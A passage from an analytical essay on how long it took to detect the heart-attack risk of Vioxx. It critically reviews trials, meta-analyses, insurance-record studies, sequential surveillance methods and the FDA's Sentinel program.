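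Later evidence was less favourable to naproxen. Varas-Lorenzo, Riera-Guardia and colleagues (2013), in *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies*, put the relative risk of heart attack at 1.06 (0.94 to 1.20) compared with taking no drug of this class. ADAPT, an Alzheimer's prevention trial, compared naproxen with placebo. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* reports hazard ratios from the trial, which are relative risks that take account of when events happen. They were above 1 for deaths from heart disease and stroke, though with wide confidence intervals. Merck replied that a low dose of naproxen might not protect the heart even if the full dose in VIGOR did.

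That reply is fair, and observational studies can also mislead, because people who need painkillers every day may be less healthy than people who do not. But confounding would have to be enormous to hide an 80% reduction in heart attacks. Naproxen may have contributed to the VIGOR result, but it almost certainly could not explain all of it.

The argument also mattered less to patients than to Merck. People with arthritis were almost always choosing between Vioxx and another painkiller, not between Vioxx and a placebo. If naproxen prevented heart attacks and Vioxx did not, a patient who switched from naproxen to Vioxx would lose that protection and face a higher risk of heart attack. The explanation was therefore a good defence against the charge that Vioxx was toxic, but a much weaker reason to prescribe it instead of naproxen to someone at risk of heart disease.

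### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

APPROVe, the polyp-prevention trial, could have a placebo group because its participants, who had all recently had polyps removed, did not need a painkiller. Investigators enrolled 2,586 people between February 2000 and November 2001 and assigned them to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years.

In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported confirmed clotting events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group, so the problem again did not show up in the death counts.

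APPROVe had fewer than a third as many patients as VIGOR but followed them for much longer, which gave it over 3,000 patient-years in each group. The formula requires about 3,000 to detect a doubling from a background rate of 0.78%, so the trial was just large enough. Merck had planned to monitor clotting events in APPROVe and believed the trial could detect an effect as large as the one in VIGOR, so Topol (2004) was a little harsh to write in *Failing the Public Health* that the danger came to light "only by happenstance". But the company had designed the trial to study polyps and started it before VIGOR's results were reported, so the timing of the result depended on how long polyps take to grow back.

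When Merck withdrew the drug, it said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. This mattered a great deal. If it was true, people who had taken Vioxx for a few months had little to worry about, and none of the earlier arthritis trials, which lasted about a year at most, could have been expected to reveal the danger. The claim rested on a division of the APPROVe results into two halves:

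| Period | Events on Vioxx (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

The contrast between the halves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts chose the 18-month division after seeing the data. The interval for the first half runs up to 2.15, so it is compatible with a doubled risk from the start. Most of the change between the halves came from the placebo group, whose rate fell by two thirds while the rate on Vioxx rose by 29%. People do not normally become much less likely to have a heart attack or stroke as they get older, so the low placebo count in the second half was probably due largely to luck, though the departure of less healthy patients may have contributed.

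To support the claim that the risk increased only after 18 months, Bresalier and colleagues tested whether the relative risk had changed over time and reported a P value of 0.01. This is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the relative risk did not really change. They wrote in the methods section that the test used the logarithm of time. In 2006 the journal published a correction stating that the analysts had used time itself, and that with the logarithm the P value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction also removed the statements that made this claim about 18 months.

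The original analysis also excluded any event more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. About 32% of the Vioxx group stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. High blood pressure led 25 people to stop taking Vioxx and 7 to stop taking the placebo. A heart attack a month after one of those 25 stopped would not have been counted, so the rule could have hidden early harm in the people most likely to suffer it.

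Investigators later tried to follow all participants for at least a year after treatment ended, and obtained follow-up data for 84% of them. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports a narrower outcome that combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes. There were 59 cases in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time, and the investigators concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

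The one decent argument left for a delay is that in the Alzheimer's trials, too, patients on Vioxx had fewer clotting events than patients on placebo for the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck had seen this pattern by 2003 and attributed it to chance, because the overall relative risk was 1.01 and its other trials did not show the same thing. A year later it accepted a similar pattern in APPROVe as real. Seeing the pattern twice is better evidence than seeing it once, but in VIGOR the groups began to separate after about a month. The evidence favours an early risk but does not establish how early.

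*Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* and a more recent review, *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, still cite the 18-month figure without mentioning the correction.

### Adding up the trials as they arrive

Merck ran many other trials of Vioxx, but most were too small or too short to show on their own whether the drug affected the risk of heart attacks. A meta-analysis combines the results of such trials. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats this each time a new trial becomes available, which shows when the combined evidence became convincing.

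Jüni and colleagues counted heart attacks in trials that compared ordinary doses of Vioxx with placebo or another painkiller in people with arthritis or chronic back pain. They found 18 such trials, all sponsored by Merck. They then ordered the trials by the year when someone outside the company could first have seen the safety data, whether through the FDA, a major conference or a journal.

Next, each trial gets a relative risk and a weight. The calculation uses the logarithm of the relative risk, so a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. When events are rare and the groups are of similar size, the variance of that logarithm is roughly 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of events in the two groups. The weight is 1 divided by the variance. VIGOR had 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so its variance is 1/20 + 1/4 = 0.30 and its weight is about 3.3.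 A trial with two heart attacks on one drug and one on the other has a variance of 1.5 and a weight of 0.67, a fifth of VIGOR's.

The pooled result is the weighted average of the logarithms, converted back into a relative risk. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, so the confidence interval narrows as trials accumulate. Jüni and colleagues used a version called random effects, which evens out the weights when trials disagree by more than chance would explain. Here they found no such disagreement. They then repeated the calculation after every addition:

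| Point in the sequence | Patients | Heart attacks | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| Next trial added | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| End of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000 the pooled relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Vioxx should have come off the market several years earlier.

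The trials before VIGOR had only 16 heart attacks among them and no sign of a difference, so the table does not show that pooling them would have exposed the danger sooner. VIGOR's split of 20 heart attacks to 4 was highly significant on its own, and adding the earlier trials weakened the result to a P value of 0.070. Pooling could still have helped by showing whether the excess also appeared in trials that compared Vioxx with something other than naproxen.

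The analysis was nearly uninformative on that question. *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib* (Walling, 2005) reprints the relative risks, which were 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) compared with naproxen, 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) compared with other painkillers, and 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) compared with placebo. The three did not differ significantly (P = 0.41), and Jüni and colleagues treated this as evidence against the naproxen explanation.

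But a test on so few heart attacks would miss even a large difference. Merging the placebo and other-painkiller results gives a relative risk of about 1.3, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.7. This is only a rough guide, because some trials contributed the same Vioxx patients to both sets of results. In December 2000, these numbers would have fit both the view that naproxen explained everything and the view that Vioxx doubled the risk. The reason to doubt the naproxen explanation was that the evidence that naproxen protects the heart was weak.

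Jüni and colleagues also found a relative risk of heart attack of 3.88 in trials where outside experts reviewed the cases and 0.79 in trials without this review. They suspected that poor classification had hidden the harm in the unreviewed trials. But VIGOR was among the reviewed trials, so naproxen may again also explain part of the difference.

### Pooling only the placebo trials

In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo comparisons. They had patient-level data from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants. Some of the data had become available only through lawsuits against Merck. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, six of the trials were unpublished and included 36% of the patients in the placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

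Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events. Their estimates changed as the data grew:

| Data available by | Relative risk (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | <0.001 |

The December 2000 estimate of 2.18 is weak support for the 2.30 from Jüni and colleagues, although the two are often quoted together. Its confidence interval includes no effect, and six months later the estimate had fallen to 1.35. Early estimates based on few events often shrink. The later rows are better evidence, and they suggest an increase in risk of about 40% compared with placebo. At the 0.52% background rate, a single trial would need about 20,000 people per group to detect an increase of 43%. That helps explain how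 several placebo-controlled trials could look reassuring while Vioxx was causing heart attacks.

MDedge reports that a Merck spokesman called the methods flawed and the conclusions incorrect, and that every member of the research team was consulting or had consulted for people suing the company. That consulting work is a good reason to check the team's choices, especially its choice of outcome.

Merck had also pooled its trials repeatedly and got a different answer, so the complaint that nobody was adding up the evidence is not quite right. *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001) reported an analysis of more than 28,000 patients that the company first ran in September 2000 and updated until 2003. It kept the naproxen trials separate and found no noticeable difference between Vioxx and placebo, or between Vioxx and the other painkillers.

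Part of the difference probably came from which outcomes were counted. Merck counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes. Including strokes diluted the result, because Vioxx had no visible effect on them in the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled (relative risk 1.02). Merck also left out deaths from other known causes. In the Alzheimer's trials, 36 patients died while taking Vioxx or soon after stopping, compared with 19 on placebo, but only 11 of the Vioxx deaths and 5 of the placebo deaths were from clotting. Merck saw no pattern in the causes of death that pointed to the drug. Ross and colleagues counted all deaths, which avoids arguments about their causes but could include deaths unrelated to clotting.

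### Was the evidence strong enough in 2000?

Both of the later analyses benefit from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that Vioxx caused heart attacks when they chose what to count. Jüni and colleagues got a much stronger result for heart attacks than for all serious cardiovascular events together, where the figure was 1.55 (interval 1.05 to 2.29). An analyst in 2000 might have chosen the broader outcome, or strokes. This is only a limited objection, because heart attacks were an obvious outcome to watch by the summer of 2000. Merck had set up its system of outside experts to judge clotting events in 1998, partly because of theories about prostacyclin, and the VIGOR results had then suggested a problem with heart attacks specifically.

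Repeated testing is a more serious problem. A single test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests the growing data ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one significant result for a harmless drug is about 19%. One standard remedy is to require a P value of about 0.01 at each of the ten looks, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. In the analysis by Jüni and colleagues, the result at the end of 2000 had a P value of 0.010, right at that threshold. The placebo-only results from June 2001 and April 2002 would not meet it.

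A strict threshold is not obviously right for safety. It makes a false alarm about a harmless drug less likely, but it leaves patients at greater risk if the drug is dangerous. A false alarm about Vioxx would have sent many patients back to older painkillers, which work about as well for arthritis but cause more ulcers and bleeds. Those harms need to be weighed against the extra heart attacks if the alarm was true.

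The number of heart attacks Vioxx would cause also depends on who takes it. Jüni and colleagues calculated that it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials. Among patients like those in Tennessee's Medicaid program, who were much more likely to have heart disease already, it would cause one for every 70. Both figures depend on the pooled relative risk of 2.24 being correct and applying equally to everyone, which is doubtful given the smaller estimates from comparisons with placebo. But the eightfold difference between them comes entirely from the patients' background rate of heart attacks, so the same evidence could justify keeping some patients on the drug and taking others off it.

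By the end of 2000 the trials justified a prominent warning, advice to keep people with heart disease off the drug, and a large trial designed to measure the risk. The case for complete withdrawal at that point was weaker than Jüni and colleagues suggest, because it depended heavily on VIGOR. It became stronger over the next 18 months as the placebo comparisons accumulated, but some of those results were unpublished.

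### How long a dedicated safety trial takes

Investigators designed the PRECISION trial to answer such a question directly. Pfizer, which then sold Celebrex, paid for the trial after the Vioxx withdrawal raised doubts about the whole class of drugs. Investigators assigned 24,081 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease to Celebrex, naproxen or ibuprofen. They began enrolling patients in October 2006 and published the results in November 2016.

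In PRECISION, about 2.3% of patients on Celebrex had a heart attack or stroke or died of a cardiovascular cause, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. These results were reassuring about Celebrex at the moderate doses tested. But more than two thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug and more than a quarter dropped out of follow-up, which tends to hide differences between drugs. The trial also had no placebo group, for the same reason as VIGOR, so it could compare the three painkillers with each other but could not show whether all of them raised the risk.

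If a similar trial of Vioxx had started when VIGOR ended in March 2000 and taken ten years, it would have reported in 2010. A smaller trial could plausibly have reported by 2002, if an ethics board had agreed to give people with heart disease a drug that was under suspicion. VIGOR took 14 months from its first patient to completion, and a trial designed only to detect a doubling of risk can be much smaller than one designed to detect subtle differences between painkillers. With patients whose yearly risk was 1.16%, about 2,000 in each group would have been enough.

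Merck considered and rejected two trials, one comparing Vioxx with another painkiller in arthritis patients and one in people with acute heart disease. It decided instead to combine the heart results of three placebo-controlled trials: the APPROVe trial, a colon cancer trial, and a six-year prostate cancer prevention trial. Together they would have included more than 25,000 patients. Merck finished the plan in October 2002, 31 months after VIGOR ended, and began the prostate trial in 2003. A single safety board was supposed to monitor all three trials, but Merck withdrew Vioxx before the board met.

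## What medical records could have shown, and how soon

By October 2002, when Merck finished its plan to combine three trials, American health insurers had been recording heart attacks among Vioxx users for more than three years. An insurer that pays for both prescriptions and hospital care keeps a record of each under the same patient number. An analyst who links these records can see, for example, that a patient collected a month's supply of Vioxx on 3 March and entered hospital with a heart attack on 20 March, even if no doctor connected the two events.

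The same files also provide the denominator missing from spontaneous reports, which is the total time people spent taking the drug. The analyst can calculate it from the date and number of days' supply on each prescription. Heart attacks suit this method because hospitals code them fairly accurately. In the validation studies that Graham later relied on, 92 to 95% of patients with a main diagnosis of heart attack had in fact had one, and the codes captured 94% of the true cases.

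But doctors choose who gets a drug rather than assigning it at random. In the California study described below, the comparison patients who took Vioxx were 72 years old on average, and those who took ibuprofen were 67, so anyone who simply counted heart attacks would have blamed Vioxx for some that were due to age. Researchers can reduce this kind of confounding in several ways, but none eliminates it.

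### Tennessee: following users and non-users

A cohort study compares how often an outcome occurs in people who take a drug and people who do not. Wayne Ray and colleagues at Vanderbilt University did this with the records of Tennessee's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes. According to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills, they wanted to know whether Vioxx had caused the heart attacks in VIGOR or naproxen had prevented them. The Tennessee records covered 24,132 people who took Vioxx and 202,916 who took no painkiller of the class that includes both drugs, a comparison group that VIGOR lacked.

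Ray and colleagues published the study in October 2002. It covered people aged 50 to 84 from January 1999 to June 2001. People taking more than 25 mg of Vioxx a day had 1.70 times the non-users' rate of serious coronary heart disease, meaning a heart attack or death from heart disease (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.95). People who had just started the high dose had 1.93 times the non-users' rate (1.09 to 3.42). New users give a fairer comparison because a group of people who have already taken a drug for a year excludes anyone who had a fatal heart attack in the first few months.

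Ray and colleagues found no evidence of extra risk at 25 mg or less, so a doctor who read their paper in 2002 could reasonably have kept prescribing the ordinary dose. APPROVe later found nearly a doubling of clotting events at 25 mg.

Few of the hundreds of thousands of people in the study were taking the drug in question at any one time. *A Modern Day Faustus* (2002), a commentary on the study, gives 237,975 patient-years for non-users and only 10,298 for current users of Vioxx and Celebrex combined. The width of the interval around 1.70 suggests that the high-dose estimate rested on about a dozen cases. The estimate was decent evidence that naproxen did not fully explain the VIGOR results, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

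### California: working back from the heart attacks

A nested case-control study also starts with a cohort, but the researchers collect detailed histories only for the people who had the outcome (the cases) and a sample of those who did not (the controls). This saves much work when the cohort is large. Graham and colleagues at the FDA, Vanderbilt and the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente used this design in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005).

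Their cohort was 1,394,764 Californians who had filled at least one prescription for Vioxx or a related painkiller from 1999 to 2001. The researchers found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in this group. For each case, they picked four controls of the same age and sex, from the same half of the state, who were still under observation on the day of the event. They checked which of these people had a painkiller prescription that covered that day. The main comparison group was "remote" users, whose last supply of any such painkiller had run out more than 60 days earlier.

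On the day of the relevant event, 68 cases and 196 controls were taking Vioxx, while 4,658 cases and 18,720 controls were remote users. The odds ratio is (68/4,658)/(196/18,720), or 1.39. Because the controls came from the people still at risk on the day of each event, this ratio estimates the relative risk.

Matching dealt with age, sex and region. To deal with existing heart disease, Graham and colleagues gave each person a risk score based on the previous year's hospital admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. The adjusted results were:

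| | Compared with remote users | Compared with Celebrex users |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, all doses | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) |
| Vioxx, 25 mg a day or less | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg a day | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) |

The high-dose estimates rest on ten cases and eight controls. Adjusting for differences between patients that appeared in the records lowered one of them from 5.03 to 3.00, and differences missing from the records could account for more of the apparent danger. Kaiser's files had little or nothing on smoking, low-dose aspirin or family history, so the team telephoned a random sample of controls, and 817 answered. The users of different painkillers did not differ significantly on any of the three. That is reassuring about Vioxx users in general, but far too few people took the high dose to check them separately.

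Comparing Vioxx with Celebrex should reduce confounding, since doctors prescribed both for much the same reasons, but the comparison with remote users is probably the better guide here. Vioxx looks worse against Celebrex partly because Celebrex users had only 0.84 times the risk of remote users, and Celebrex probably does not prevent heart attacks. In December 2004 the National Cancer Institute halted a trial in which patients taking 400 mg of Celebrex a day had 2.5 times the risk of heart attack and stroke. The 0.84 figure may be due to chance, or the risk score may have overcorrected for Celebrex users' poorer health. Ray, who was also part of this team, had consulted for Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, and for plaintiffs' lawyers in the Vioxx litigation.

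The naproxen finding was firmer because it rested on 367 cases. Naproxen users had 1.14 times the risk of remote users (1.00 to 1.30), with no sign of the protection Merck had proposed.

Graham and colleagues also reported that people who had an event on the standard dose had been taking Vioxx for an average of 113 days, and considered this consistent with an early risk. This is weak evidence against the 18-month claim, because if most people in ordinary practice take a painkiller for short periods, most of the heart attacks they have while taking it will come early whether or not the drug caused them.

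The data ended in December 2001, but the FDA did not post a preliminary version of the study until 2 November 2004, and *The Lancet* published the final version in January 2005. An analyst with the same records in early 2002 could have concluded that naproxen was probably not protective and that high doses of Vioxx looked dangerous. The evidence on ordinary doses would still have been inconclusive.

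### How many people had heart attacks because of Vioxx?

Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The calculation needs three numbers:

extra cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Americans filled 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. The published range implies about 7.3 million patient-years, or 25 days per prescription. For the background rate, the researchers used 7.9 per 1,000 patient-years from a large trial of Celebrex and 12.4 per 1,000 from Tennessee Medicaid. They took the relative risks from Merck's own trials, using 5 for the high dose (VIGOR) and 2 for the standard dose (APPROVe). With these inputs the formula gives:

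| | Patient-years | Relative risk | Extra cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | Extra cases at 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 1.28 million | 5 | 40,600 | 63,700 |
| Standard dose | 6.02 million | 2 | 47,500 | 74,600 |
| Total | 7.3 million | | 88,100 | 138,300 |

The relative risks are the least certain part of the estimate, and they are on the high side. The relative risk of 5 comes from a comparison with naproxen based on 24 heart attacks, yet it accounts for nearly half the total while applying to less than a fifth of the use. Replacing 5 and 2 with the California study's own figures of 3.00 and 1.23 lowers the range to about 31,000 to 49,000. The true number was probably in the tens of thousands and could have exceeded 100,000.

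The number of deaths is even less certain. Graham and colleagues cited a national fatality rate of 44% for serious coronary heart disease and inferred that many of the extra cases were fatal. But most of the excess in VIGOR was in nonfatal heart attacks, and in APPROVe the same number of patients died in each group.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues give a much larger figure, writing that Vioxx potentially caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiply the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by 80 million users, which gives 1.28 million.

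The estimate of 1.3 million extra events assumes that all 80 million users took Vioxx for as long as the patients in APPROVe. That trial was designed to keep people on the drug every day for three years, whereas many of the 80 million probably took it for weeks or months. The trial's excess was about 7.2 events per 1,000 patient-years, so it took more than two years of treatment to produce 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. If all 80 million users had taken the drug for that long, they would have accumulated nearly 180 million patient-years, about 24 times the American total. If worldwide use was instead three times American use, APPROVe's excess rate would give about 160,000 extra events. That is only a rough guess, but 1.3 million is not credible without evidence that people elsewhere took far more Vioxx than Americans did.

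### Comparing patients with themselves

Researchers can also run a case-crossover study, which compares each person who had a heart attack with the same person at an earlier time. If Vioxx causes heart attacks, people should be taking it more often just before their heart attack than some months earlier. Someone's sex, genes and lifelong habits are the same in both periods, so they cannot confound the comparison, even if nobody recorded them.

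Only people whose use changed contribute to the result. Suppose 60 patients were taking the drug just before their heart attack but not in the earlier period, and 30 were taking it in the earlier period but not just before. The relative risk is 60/30, or 2.

The design works best for sudden events and drugs that people take on and off, so it suits heart attacks and painkillers quite well. It has trouble with anything that changes between the two periods. For example, an approaching heart attack can cause shoulder or back pain, and a doctor might prescribe a painkiller for the pain. The painkiller would then appear to have caused the heart attack.

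A drug's growing popularity creates a similar problem. Suppose 10% of people take a harmless pill in the earlier period and 15% take it in the later one, and a person's use in one period is independent of their use in the other. Then 13.5% of people take it only in the later period (0.15 × 0.90) and 8.5% only in the earlier one (0.10 × 0.85). The design would produce a relative risk of 1.6 for this harmless pill. New drugs often spread this way, so the bias is likely to be worst in the first years after launch, when detection matters most.

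### Britain: two years or three?

Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied the case-control and case-crossover designs to the records of British general practitioners to see how soon each could have detected the harm. They found 3,218 first heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure among people who had taken Vioxx between its UK launch in May 1999 and its withdrawal.

The case-control analysis compared people currently taking Vioxx with people whose last prescription was more than six months old. Since everyone in the study had taken the drug at some point, this comparison removes many differences between people who get such prescriptions and people who don't. But some people stop taking a drug because their health worsens. Patients who stopped taking Vioxx because of high blood pressure, for instance, would raise the risk in the comparison group and make the drug look safer than it was.

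After two years of data, the relative risk was 1.48, which was not significant (0.95 to 2.32). After three years it was 1.46 and significant (1.18 to 1.81). Over the whole period it fell to 1.18 (1.08 to 1.29).

In the case-crossover analysis, the researchers compared the three months before each event with up to four earlier three-month periods, with a three-month gap so that use in one period would not carry over into the next. This gave a significant result a year sooner. The relative risk was 3.94 after two years (1.88 to 8.25) and 1.83 over the whole period (1.53 to 2.18).

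Moslemzadeh and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer designs that compare patients with themselves, though they acknowledge that rising use of a drug inflates these designs' estimates. The bias could be large here because, after only two years, many of the earlier periods fell soon after the launch, when few people were taking Vioxx. The estimate started near 4 and fell by more than half as the market matured, as one would expect from this bias, although early estimates based on few events also tend to shrink. The case-control design avoids the problem by comparing cases and controls on the same dates, and it did not give a significant result until the third year.

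A variant called the case-time-control design corrects for rising use of a drug. Researchers run the same before-and-after comparison in people who did not have a heart attack, then divide the heart attack patients' result by this one. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Danish study that used this correction and detected the link between Vioxx and heart attacks after 1.5 years, while a cohort analysis of the same registers took 3.5 years. The Danish result supports early detection better than their own two-year result does.

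### Continental records and the autumn of 2000

Patadia and colleagues found no signal in WHO reports until after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx. The earliest signal comes from their reconstruction of what an analyst could have seen in seven European health-record databases covering about 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, the relative risk of a heart attack on Vioxx was 4.5 (2.84 to 6.72), far above their threshold of 2. It fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001 and settled around 2 after 2002.

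They compared Vioxx users with people not taking Vioxx and acknowledge that their method does not correct for confounding. Their counts suggest that confounding had a large effect. In 2000 the databases contained 49 heart attacks in about 5,562 patient-years of Vioxx use, or 8.8 per 1,000. That is within the range of 7.9 to 12.4 that Graham and colleagues used as the background rate for American painkiller users. For the relative risk to be 4.5, the comparison group must have had only about 2 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, which is very low for older people with arthritis. Heart attack rates differ between countries, so this is not proof, but most of the early signal was probably due to differences between the people who took Vioxx and those who did not.

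An analyst in 2000 would also have had to wait for access to the data, which Patadia and colleagues estimate could have taken six months to a year. That delay would have moved the signal into 2001, at least half a year after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The records could have helped settle the argument over naproxen, but they would not have provided the first warning.

All these researchers knew in advance which drug and which injury to look for. An analyst who screens 1,000 drugs for 100 kinds of injury makes 100,000 comparisons, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false signals. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, which linked Vioxx and Celebrex to heart attacks using population data, similarly warns about multiple testing when such methods are used prospectively. False signals are a serious objection to claims that analysts would have found the danger in medical records without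 already suspecting it. The objection is much weaker from the summer of 2000 onward, because the FDA then knew from VIGOR exactly what to test.

The detection lag is the time from a product's release until there is sufficient evidence of harm. If we take the corrected Danish result and the British case-control result as the plausible limits, and add the delay in getting data, analysts could have had reasonable evidence from records sometime between 2001 and early 2003. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

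### Checking again and again

The analyses above were single studies or reconstructions. Active surveillance repeatedly searches records for raised harm rates, on a planned basis, without waiting for anyone to report a problem. As with cumulative meta-analysis, each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, by Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, describes a system for monitoring new vaccines that used sequential testing to account for this.

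The usual version compares *c*, the number of cases observed so far, with *m*, the number expected if the drug is harmless. It calculates a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = *c* ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*)

The score is zero if *c* is no larger than *m*. Otherwise it measures how much better the observed count fits a raised rate than the background rate. Before starting, analysts choose a threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however many times they check the data. The threshold depends on how long they plan to monitor, but it is usually between 3 and 4.

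Suppose a health plan's members take Vioxx for a total of 500 patient-years each quarter. At the background rate of 0.52% a year, the plan should expect 2.6 heart attacks a quarter. If the drug doubles the risk, the counts might look like this:

| End of quarter | Expected so far (*m*) | Observed so far (*c*) | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 15 | 2.61 |
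| 4 | 10.4 | 21 | 4.16 |

A one-off test would have given a significant result in the second quarter, with a P value of about 0.04, but the sequential test doesn't give one until the fourth because it adjusts for repeated looks at the data. That delay seems reasonable for a result that could take a useful drug away from patients.

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown et al., 2007) reports a test of this kind on past data from nine American health plans. The test covered five drug-injury pairs already known to be real, including Vioxx and heart attacks, and two pairs in which the drug was thought harmless. It gave signals for four of the five real pairs, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and for neither of the harmless ones. Counted from Vioxx's American launch, that range would run from June 2000 to August 2002. This fits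 the other reconstructions, but the range covers all four signals and is not a result for Vioxx alone. Two harmless pairs are also too few to estimate how often such a system would raise false alarms.

Sequential testing protects against false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by confounding. If analysts underestimate the background rate, a harmless drug will eventually cross the threshold, and with enough data it will cross quickly.

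### The system the FDA built afterwards

The FDA now runs Sentinel, a national active surveillance program that Congress required in a 2007 law. Insurers and health systems convert their patients' data into a common format but keep the data themselves instead of sending them to a central database. To answer a question about a drug, the program's coordinating center sends each organisation the same analysis code. The organisations run it on their own computers and return summary results, which the center combines.

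The Sentinel Initiative reported in October 2025 that 138.7 million people with both medical and drug coverage were contributing new data. The database held 1.5 billion patient-years of data. Its 541.5 million patient identifiers outnumbered the American population because people who change insurers can get a new one. The FDA can often complete a standard analysis in months, while a custom-built study might take years.

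According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the FDA advanced 86 studies through Sentinel in those three years. In 17 of them the agency concluded that it did not need to act. Four contributed to label changes and one to a product withdrawal. The rest included studies still in progress, surveys of how people use drugs, and work on methods.

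Most of these studies tested suspicions that arose elsewhere. One of the label changes, for example, concerned beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, and dangerously low blood sugar in children. The FDA first noticed the problem in a published report of a single infant, then used Sentinel to measure how often it happened. Such tests are valuable, and finding that a suspected harm is absent can be as useful as confirming one. But Sentinel has much less of a record of discovering harms on its own.

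The FDA has also tried to use it that way, by scanning a drug's users for increases in many kinds of diagnosis at once. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, the scan flagged nausea, constipation, obesity and weight loss, all of which were known side effects or reasons for taking the drug. By the time of the Sentinel Operations Center report, the FDA had judged two statistical alerts from these scans worth a formal review, and it had closed both at the preliminary stage. The program is still young, and the scans may have found little because there was little to find, but there is not yet evidence that they would catch another Vioxx if no one already suspected the harm.

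Insurance claims often lack the clinical detail needed to assess a drug safety concern. A bill to an insurer shows that a patient had a blood test but often not the result. From 2016 to 2021 the FDA considered using Sentinel's main analysis system for 330 safety concerns and judged it inadequate for 197, largely because claims lack such detail, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* reports that the FDA used the system for the other 133 concerns and had closed 54 of the evaluations.

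Heart attacks are among the easier outcomes to study, and the FDA plans to use Sentinel to monitor them in users of several newer anti-inflammatory drugs, including Olumiant and Rinvoq. *Real World Evidence for Post-Marketing Drug Safety Outcomes* (Lyons, 2026) describes a Sentinel project on a harder outcome, examining whether semaglutide and related drugs affect the risk of intentional self-harm.

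If Vioxx were launched today and 1% of the people now contributing data took it, Sentinel would accumulate about 3,800 patient-years of use every day. A doubling of the heart attack rate from its background of 0.52% would typically cross a threshold of 4 after about 2,000 patient-years, or half a day of use. A 20% increase would take about 11 days of use. But the data would take months to reach the FDA, which would also need a very accurate estimate of the background rate. Underestimating that rate by a sixth would make a harmless drug look like one that raises the risk by 20%.

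## How the company's and the regulator's incentives prolonged the delay

Better surveillance could have shortened only part of the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, because Merck and the FDA already had evidence of harm for much of that time. If we accept Jüni and colleagues' analysis of the pooled trials, the evidence was sufficient by the end of 2000. On that basis, the detection lag, from the start of sales until the evidence was sufficient, was about 19 months. The action lag, from then until the withdrawal, was about 45 months, or 70% of the total.

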